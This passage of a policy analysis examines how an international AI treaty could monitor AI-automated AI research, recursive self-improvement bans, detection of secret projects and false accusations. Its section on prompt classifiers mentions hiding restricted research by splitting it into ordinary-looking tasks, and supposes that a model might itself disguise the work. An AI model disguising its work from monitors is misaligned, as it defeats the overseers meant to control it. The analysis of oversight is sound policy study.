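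If a treaty took effect today, it would have to rely mainly on physical access to data centres. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres would have to either accept continuous on-site monitoring or keep their chips switched off until better technology was ready. The coding startup's cloud provider might therefore have to shut down its chips temporarily.

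## When a permitted product can do prohibited research

Even a perfect classifier of chip activity could show only that a data centre was running finished models, not whether a model was fixing payroll software or working out a better way to train AI. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap in the MIRI draft because, as of August 2025, they saw little danger in running existing models. Since then, leading laboratories have delegated much of their own research to the models they sell.

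### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on Anthropic's securities filing. Scientific American reported that Claude's share of merged code was just over 80% earlier in the year, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its Claude Code tool in early 2025.

These percentages measure how much code AI writes, which is weak evidence of faster research. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

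Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce the estimate, and people still supervised Claude. A stricter definition of leading a project could give a much lower number from the same records.

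The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody else can repeat the analysis.

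### Whether inference is still harmless

Some of this evidence supports the MIRI team's original judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. Claude also does its research inside a company with thousands of experts and enormous clusters for experiments. A treaty would end the large experiments, and nobody has measured how much the same models would achieve without them. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

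The treaty's limits depend on research being slow. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, those gains would offset the gap between the Monitored Threshold and the ceiling for new models in a little over four years. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, efficiency would increase ninefold a year and offset the gap in about two years. METR measured improvement in models, not in training efficiency, so this calculation only illustrates the possible effect.

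AI models that can do research also weaken the treaty's main deterrent, the threat of prison, because a few people willing to take that risk could direct many copies of a model. Scher points out that a secret project needs both experts and chips until models become good at AI research, after which it needs only chips.

Using a permitted product for prohibited research may not take many chips. A model like Kimi K2.5 fits on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, those chips could in theory generate about 250,000 tokens a second. Generating text is usually much less efficient than training, but a tenth of that speed would still support 500 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each, if the chips had enough memory to hold all their work. The copies would have to share the chips with any experiments they ran.

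Barnett, also at MIRI, would permit inference on existing systems because they are not "catastrophically dangerous". That category includes any model that can substantially help to develop a dangerous one, or that somebody could modify to do so. The evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to confidently exclude today's best models from that category, though it doesn't prove that they belong there. A treaty signed now would also permit newer models than the ones Scher and colleagues had in mind. The judgement of August 2025 is therefore no longer a sound reason to leave all inference unrestricted.

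### One assistant, two kinds of customer

The models that speed up AI research are commercial products. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that Codex, the coding assistant it sells, was accelerating its research projects. OpenAI's staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones.

Suppose a bank rents the coding startup's assistant to speed up a slow database, and an AI researcher rents it to speed up a training run. Both tasks require much the same skills. Under the MIRI draft, the product and the bank's request are lawful, but the researcher's request may be restricted research. Banning the product would also deny it to the bank, so the treaty would have to separate the product's permitted uses from its prohibited ones or make the product less capable.

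### Reading prompts and outputs

Scher suggests running classifiers on everything that passes through a model, including prompts, tool use and answers. AI companies already do this to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Scher thinks extending the classifiers to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covered every request would be much harder.

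Most software customers would notice little. The bank's database looks nothing like a neural network, so its engineers would rarely trigger an alarm, though some might object to having their private code scanned. Scher's version would automate the checking and bring in a human reviewer only when needed.

The classifier would cause far more trouble for customers who do machine learning. The hospital supplier's engineers write training loops, choose network designs and look for ways to save computation, which all resembles work on a general model. To distinguish the two, the classifier would need information about what the code was for. Providers could apply a looser filter to application companies that register their projects, but a registered company could then do restricted research under an approved project description.

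False alarms would be a problem even with an accurate classifier. A service might host a million coding sessions a day, ten of which involve restricted research. If the classifier caught all ten and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, reviewers would face about 1,010 cases a day, and only about 1% of them would involve restricted research. Someone could also hide this research by splitting it into tasks that each look ordinary, such as speeding up matrix multiplication. Scher warns that the model, too, might disguise the work.

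Classifiers cover only monitored chips, so they do not apply to a researcher who downloads an open-weight model and runs it in an office. Scher writes that inspectors would need to cover virtually every relevant cluster to have high confidence.

### Running only approved models

Inspectors could instead control which models the chips run. A treaty could list forbidden models, allow any model below a certain size, or allow only models on an approved list. Scher leans towards an approved list because nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of AI research.

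To get a model onto the list, a developer might remove research skills after training, train the model to refuse research requests, or keep the relevant material out of its training data. Scher says all these methods currently have serious weaknesses. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The nearest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

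If the list of models approved for ordinary software customers includes the best coding models, it prevents very little research. If it excludes them, a bank that uses one of them as an assistant has to switch to a weaker model, although a treaty of this kind is supposed to leave existing products in use.

Companies that train models would have a different problem, because every update creates a new set of parameters. The coding startup that retrains its model on customers' reactions every five hours would need a new approval almost five times a day. Inspectors could approve a base model along with any light fine-tuning of it, but fine-tuning can also restore skills that the developer removed. The hospital supplier would be better off with an automatic exemption for small models that can process only images.

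### Keeping new models from learning to program

A treaty could also try to keep new models from becoming good at AI research. Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would identify the training data, check how much of it is code, and test the model after trying to draw out its abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it.

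A percentage limit on code still allows a large run to include a lot of it. At the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a dense 30-billion-parameter model on about 5.6 trillion tokens, and a 5% limit would allow 280 billion tokens of code. The coding startup planned to use only 100 billion tokens in its second year. But nearly all of them would be code, so applying the limit to each run would forbid its business. Applying it to all the data a model has ever been trained on would be fairer, if the startup could find out what data was used to train the model it downloaded.

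The rule would barely affect the imaging supplier, whose data contains scans. New general models would be poor at programming, so software customers would keep using old ones for as long as those stayed useful. The rule can keep research skills out of future models, but the old models that already have them would remain on sale.

The testing half of the rule is no more secure, since a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

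### Withholding the weights

If developers keep the parameters of their most capable models private, customers can use those models only through a service that the developer or a licensed host can monitor. Scher lists better security, rules on publishing weights, and company policies as ways to keep parameters private, but doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced government from stealing them. The closest precedent is the 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to add certain hacking software to its control list.

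This would not affect a company that only rents models. The coding startup needs parameters it can retrain, so it would have to use older open models or ask a host to do the training. A hospital that runs a general model on its own computers to keep patients' records private would also be limited to older open models.

Withholding would have to begin before a treaty took effect, since no one can recall a published file. It also works best combined with monitoring, because a classifier can check the prompts sent to a model that is available only through a hosted service. Of the four responses, this pairing probably does the least harm to ordinary customers. Closely monitoring only the most capable hosted models would reduce the number of machine-learning companies affected. People could still do research with open models already in circulation, and they will be able to do more if those models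 keep improving.

### Proposals to ban recursive self-improvement

Some people want to restrict AI-led AI research directly. Reason reports that Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X in November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which Casar's proposed "skinny bill" targets. He said in an interview that "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control. The September bill does not define the term.

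The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, wants such a ban in a deal between the United States and China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if China accepted the ban while American export controls stayed in place, it would lose its best chance of catching up and be worse off than with no deal. The controls leave China short of chips, and one way for it to compensate is to use AI to find more efficient algorithms. The institute therefore proposes that China accept an RSI ban and that the United States open up the world's chip supply to China on equal terms. Until then, it would keep the controls as leverage.

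This gives China a reason to sign, which many proposals lack. It might also let Chinese companies overtake American ones, as LawAI acknowledges. More chips in more places would mean more work for inspectors, especially if the ban proved hard to enforce.

LawAI describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the use of AI to automate AI development, and a partial ban as one that would "limit the use of AIs to improve AI algorithms". This outline for negotiators leaves out how much automation is too much. Even within one company, the term has been used in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said that the company was "not there yet". A few months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next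 generation of AI, and wrote that this was already starting to happen across the industry.

The table applies four possible wordings to three kinds of work.

| Wording | An engineer uses an assistant to speed up training | AI agents run experiments and people choose the next step | A model builds its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The September bill bans systems with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | The assistant may be illegal whatever its use | The agents are probably illegal | Illegal |
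| LawAI would limit the use of AI to improve algorithms | Restricted if it improves the algorithm | Restricted | Illegal |
| A ban on AI leading research | Legal | Depends on what "leading" means | Illegal |
| A ban on fully autonomous RSI | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

The bill's wording depends on what a system can do, so it would cover the bank's coding assistant. The other three wordings depend on what people do with the system, so they would let the assistant stay on sale. If Casar wants a bill that ordinary software companies can accept, this difference matters more than the length of the text.

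### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Anthropic calls an experiment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting a longer version into law, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. This is one of its five principles for legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

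A waiting period avoids part of the problem of definition. Evaluators can establish when a model finished training, and could then search the company's logs for capabilities research that used it in the following two weeks. They would still have to decide which work was "aimed at" improving capabilities, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Customers would be unaffected, since the rule covers only Anthropic's own use of its model.

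The delay would be modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modelled the effects of keeping such rules in place as AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

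These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If that is roughly right, it supports the MIRI draft's decision to restrict research as well as training.

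Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, made a simpler calculation: if the point of no return is six model generations away, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Lifland is more positive about waiting periods but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiates with China.

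### A narrow ban or a ban on normal engineering

An RSI ban has some political advantages. It would directly affect a handful of laboratories, and if the text regulated uses, startups could keep selling coding assistants. People could still do research, so it is much less restrictive than the MIRI draft. A ban is also easier to agree on when a leading developer already says it would avoid the practice, and Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors without human involvement. Casar hopes for Republican votes.

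Inspectors might also find AI systems that do research easier to supervise than human researchers, because a model's work runs on chips and can leave a written record, while a person can think of a prohibited idea unobserved. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

However, there is no sharp boundary between using AI to build better models and ordinary engineering. Amodei describes a spectrum from models that build their successors unaided to "mundane and unremarkable" jobs that companies have given AI for years, such as writing code to filter data or making a chip's arithmetic more efficient. More efficient arithmetic can reduce both the cost of training and the amount customers are charged. With Claude writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, a rule against any AI contribution to better models would require the company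 to reorganise almost everything its engineers do.

A company could comply with a rule against full autonomy merely by having an employee approve each step. An employee who accepts a hundred proposals an hour from a team of agents is only formally involved in the research.

Drafters might try to set a number between these extremes, such as a maximum share of research that AI may lead. Anthropic's 26% shows that a company can produce such a figure, but if the law depended on it, the company would have a strong reason to name a person as the leader of each project. A limit on acceleration would be even harder to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra, who works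 at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the company has already crossed it. If people can disagree about this after an 11-week investigation with the company's cooperation, Chinese and American inspectors probably would too.

Lifland's group favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would avoid having to decide whether a person or a model did the research. Inspectors would still have to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers, and the most capable coding models would be used for both.

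If an RSI ban replaced the MIRI draft, it would leave a large gap, because human researchers could keep training bigger models. If it were added to the draft, it would change little on paper, because the draft presumably restricts the same research whether a person or a model does it. The ban would be useful mainly for requiring laboratories and hosting companies to record when their most capable models work on AI research, and to show those records to inspectors. Most of the bank's requests would not appear in the records, but some of the hospital supplier's would, and the supplier would have to explain them.

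## Finding undeclared work and limiting false accusations

Records and classifiers work only on companies and chips that inspectors already know about. To find undeclared work, governments would need other tools, which could also lead them to accuse innocent people.

### Why research is harder to find than training

The largest training runs are hard to hide because of the buildings they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could find most data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and a government that tried to hide a 10-megawatt site might succeed. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and relies on public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

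At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 28 hours to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24. To enforce such a low ceiling, governments would have to rely less on spotting buildings and more on tracking chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Of the 20.2 million AI chips already made, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for.

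Research can take far fewer chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to calculate the total computation used in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

| Innovation | What it does | Computation in the paper | Hardware, in H100s |
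|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a costly step in the transformer | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training data structures among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A limit on total computation equal to that used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would also have ruled out only about half. Scher puts GPT-2's training at roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI draft's Monitored Threshold. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

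Barnett could not count failed experiments or most of the later work that confirmed the methods in larger models, so these innovations took more computation than the study reports. The study also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. The computation used to develop new methods was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, although some of the growth probably came from researchers having more chips available.

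### How far small experiments can go

Small experiments can greatly understate how much computation a new method saves at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about 1/8 as much computation as the LSTM. It needed 1/29 as much to reach a higher level, and an estimated 1/77 or so for models of the size common in 2017.

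Some methods show almost no benefit at first. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. It made little difference in those models but became important in large ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped models of every size.

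Inventing the transformer took less computing power than a single H100 provides, but its full value appeared only in much larger models. A small hidden group could therefore discover an important method without knowing how important it was. To find out, the group would need a bigger cluster, where inspectors who review training code might notice the method.

This protection may weaken under a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods worked best at large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because they expected computing power to keep growing. A treaty that kept training small would give researchers a reason to look for methods that suit small models. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to what hidden research could achieve, and nobody has measured the difference.

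### The people who could do the research

Inspectors could look for researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are 5,000 researchers at the leading companies. They counted 2,708 listed contributors to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5, and added an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Much broader groups include the about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences and the millions who have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

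If there were 30,000 people to interview, interviewing each of them once a year would mean about 120 interviews every working day. That would be a large but possible programme. Interviewing would become less useful as AI models took over more of the research.

A treaty could also give researchers less reason to break the rules. In 1994 the United States, Russia and other governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. An AI treaty would end many researchers' careers. Paying them to do permitted research might prevent more violations than monitoring where they work, which the MIRI draft also proposes.

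### Which tools suit which violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company, and a researcher with few resources.

| Tool | Secret state project | Known company | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Strong, but they may need asylum | Strong, because many employees would know | Weak, because few people would know |
| Interviews | Weak if the government controls the witnesses | Strong | Useful if inspectors already know the person |
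| Financial and other intelligence | The main tool for foreign governments | Useful for checking hiring and chip rentals | Limited and intrusive |
| Search warrants | Need the government's cooperation | Strong once there is specific evidence | Strong if the local police cooperate |
| Published papers and online posts | Rarely useful | Sometimes useful | Often the best lead |

Whistleblowers are probably the most valuable of these sources. Baker and colleagues point out that they could reveal AI development even if it were spread over small clusters, which most physical methods can't detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could be using human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, within a year.

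*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, while money played a part in 27% of cases. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four received death threats. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, which would be a long time for a secret AI project. The sample came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, most of them American, so it is weak evidence about people who stayed silent or whom nobody believed.

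Beri and Baker recommend offering whistleblowers rewards, legal protection, and anonymous reporting, and having enough staff to sift the tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. According to the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*, it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, the National Law Review reports. A treaty would need a separate fund to reward people who expose secret state projects, because there might be no fine to share.

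The MIRI draft offers no rewards to whistleblowers, partly because governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. It does offer strong protection, requiring governments to prevent retaliation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat confidentiality agreements as void where they block a report. The draft also promises to protect a whistleblower's identity, but this conflicts with its rule that the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project could not safely rely on the promise, so the draft should state that the promise overrides the rule.

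Interviews have a similar weakness. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. This would protect a researcher at an ordinary company, but for a researcher on a secret state project, the supervising government would also be their employer.

Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country issue search warrants. Research usually leaves notes and experiment logs, so a search can produce good evidence. The draft instead relies on challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 a year in each country. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. A treaty on AI should let inspections go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or let Scher's judge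 decide.

Finding lone researchers deserves the least effort. Scher expects them to make little or slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach to AI. Looking for them in advance would mean watching a great many innocent people, so it makes more sense to rely on public clues and tips.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose inspectors use software to screen 20,000 companies, of which 20 are breaking the rules. The software catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other companies.

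| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violators | 19 | 1 |
| 19,980 other companies | About 200 | About 19,780 |

Inspectors would have about 219 flags, of which only 9% would be correct. If there were only two violators, the share of correct flags would fall to about 1%. Inspectors wouldn't know which case applied, because nobody would know how many violators there were.

American officials have faced this problem with lie detectors. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, described a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. About 1,600 people fail if the agency sets the test to catch eight spies, and it catches only two if it sets the test so that about 40 innocent people fail. The expert committee that Fienberg chaired concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for the government to rely on in screening employees. The National Research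 Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) noted that an agency might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal people to raise its chance of catching one threat.

Scher includes lie detection among the possible tools for an AI treaty, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown it to be reliable. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Using lie detection this way is reasonable for someone already under suspicion, but not for tens of thousands of researchers.

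A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. If another equally accurate method examined the 219 flagged companies, it would flag about 18 of the violators and two of the others, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be right. The improvement would be much smaller if both methods reacted to the same thing, such as unusual training code, because both would then flag a company whose code was unusual but legal.

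Narrowing the pool of suspects before using the software also reduces false accusations. If tips and financial records narrowed the search to 200 companies that included all 20 violators, the original software would correctly flag 19 of them and falsely flag about two other companies. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing made the same argument about polygraphs. Testing 20,000 employees could put about 3,000 innocent people under review, so the speaker wanted to use the test only after investigators had other evidence.

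The first response to a flag should therefore be a private request for an explanation and records. Inspectors should search a company only if they have a second, independent reason, and a court should punish it only for what the evidence proves, however high the company's score. If a large prohibited run seemed to be under way, inspectors would be justified in acting faster and pausing it for a few days, with a fixed date by which they must prove their case or let the company continue.

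A false accusation between governments could start a war. The MIRI draft allows cyberattacks and even military strikes, as a last resort, if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The Executive Council would review each action, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand. The draft should require independent confirmation before any use of force.

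### Mistakes, accidental discoveries and penalties

Even when a flag is correct, the violation may be an honest mistake. A company could underestimate its training compute, or believe that its research was too specialised to count. The draft requires penalties that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" but strong enough to deter. It leaves the punishment itself to each government, so the same mistake could lead to a warning in one country and a prison sentence in another.

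A common scale of penalties would be fairer. A company that promptly reported a small overrun could correct it without a penalty, while a careless one would pay a fine. Only people who deliberately broke the rules or hid the evidence would face prison terms like those in the Sanders and Casar bill.

Accidental discoveries need separate treatment. Suppose the coding startup's engineers find a method that halves the cost of training any model while they are trying to lower their computing bill. They could report it through the draft's secure channels, but the draft does not guarantee them immunity, and engineers who fear prison may keep quiet. Drafters should protect anyone who reports promptly and stops the work. They could also compensate the company, which may have lost its most valuable invention.

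Reporting the discovery could spread it. Under the draft, the report would go to the Research Controls division, and so to every member country's representative there. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, describes a similar problem with international safety reviews. If rival governments staff the reviewing body, each will expect its secrets to leak and help any hidden project the others are running. The startup's government could instead report only the general type of discovery. The other governments would then have to trust that government not to use the method secretly, so a small joint team might need to see the details.

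### Appeals and trade secrets

Only governments can raise disputes under the draft. An accused government has five days to clarify the facts, and the Executive Council can then step in. A company has no right to challenge a finding against it, and its own government might rather sacrifice the company than argue with a rival.

Accused companies and individuals should be able to appeal to independent judges, who would have a deadline for ruling. The accused would need to know enough of the evidence to answer it, which is difficult if it came from a spy or a whistleblower. A lawyer with security clearance could examine the secret evidence on a company's behalf. Until the judges ruled, the company should be able to keep serving its existing models.

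In the screening example, inspectors who read the code of every flagged company would see the trade secrets of about 200 innocent ones. Asking narrow questions first would avoid much of this exposure. Scher and colleagues note that staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. The same rules should apply to AI inspectors. Inspectors should also delete what they copied once they have cleared a company, and the treaty should provide compensation for any losses they caused.

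### The objection that these powers invite abuse

A government that can interview researchers, track their jobs and search their computers could use the same powers against critics. An official could accuse a dissident of restricted research, and the evidence would be too technical or too secret for the public to judge.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but think that continuing to develop AI is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might gain unrivalled power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries, and transparency.

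The comparison is strongest for readers who think somebody could soon build a controllable superintelligence. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that developers would lose control of it. People who consider superintelligence unlikely would see only the new powers. The existing surveillance offers little reassurance, because many people already object to it. The American and Chinese vetoes would also weaken oversight by several countries.

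Carlsmith takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but still finds the objection powerful. High confidence that nobody anywhere was doing secret research would require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary", much more so than controls on chips. Carlsmith thinks an agreement focused on computing power could hold for at least a few years without that confidence, but doubts it could last for decades if algorithms kept improving.

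For a treaty meant to last a few years, governments could accept missing some small research projects and lower the compute limits to compensate. They could begin with whistleblower channels, which Scher considers minimally invasive, and require a judge's approval for searches. Carlsmith also suggests sunset clauses, which would end these powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them.
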